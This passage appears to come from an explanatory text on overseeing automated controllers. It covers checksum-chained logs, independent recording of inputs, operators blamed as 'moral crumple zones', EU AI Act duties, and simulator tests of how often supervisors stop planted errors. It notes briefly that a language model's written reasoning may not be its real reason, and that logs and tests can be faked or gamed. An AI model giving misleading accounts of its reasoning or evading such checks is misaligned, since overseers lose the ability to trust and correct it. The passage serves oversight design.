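Someone with access to the log can also change it. Software can make changes visible by giving each entry a checksum, which is a short code computed from the entry's text and the previous checksum. If someone alters the approval time from 14:07 to 14:05, that entry's checksum no longer matches, and neither do any of the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recompute all the checksums, so the company has to regularly deposit the latest one with someone else, such as the regulator.

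Checksums cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written, such as an input that a faulty or hacked controller recorded but never used. It is therefore safer to have separate equipment record the measurements, the filter's decision and the final order, so that investigators can compare them with the controller's records.

The recorded explanation shows what the operator was told, which may not be the real reason for the action. This applies especially to the written reasoning of language models. If the log includes every input, the software version and any random numbers used, engineers can rerun the decision and test the stated reason.

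Detailed logs may also change how operators behave. If managers treat quick approvals as negligence, operators may open the simulation and wait a minute without reading it. The log would then make supervision look more careful even though it had not improved.

### Who is responsible when supervision fails

An approval in the log makes the operator easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technical system and its makers, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the invented case with three simultaneous alerts, a supervisor who approves the third action at minute 19 is too late through no fault of their own.

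There is a reasonable case for keeping a named person responsible, because someone must have the authority to refuse an action, and people may check more carefully if they will have to answer for the result. But the AI Act places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, not the individual supervisor. The provider must make effective oversight possible, and the deployer must give its staff the training, authority and support they need. If an operator could not have intervened, these duties are a reason to look first at the two companies.

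In practice, companies may do much less. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Another IAPP article, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes an expert named Walter, who complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea". A chart can show who was on duty, but not whether that person could have recognised the error and stopped it before the deadline.

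A company can answer that question by testing oversight as engineers test a brake. Suppose the controller carries out each action unless the supervisor objects, and the company plants wrong actions in a simulator. If supervisors notice 95% of these actions, recognise 73% of those as wrong and object in time to 90% of the ones they recognise, they stop about 62% (0.95 × 0.73 × 0.9). A safety calculation that assumed they stop 90% would be wrong, and the company would have to give supervisors more time, strengthen the filter or stop counting the supervisor as a safeguard.

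A company could also manipulate such a test by planting errors that are easy to spot. The regulator or engineers from another company should choose the errors, and should include cases like the failed boiler, where nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The results would also make blame fairer after an accident. If most trained operators missed the same error in the simulator, the fault lies mainly with the people who designed and approved the arrangement. If nearly all of them caught it with minutes to spare, it is reasonable to ask why the operator on duty did not.
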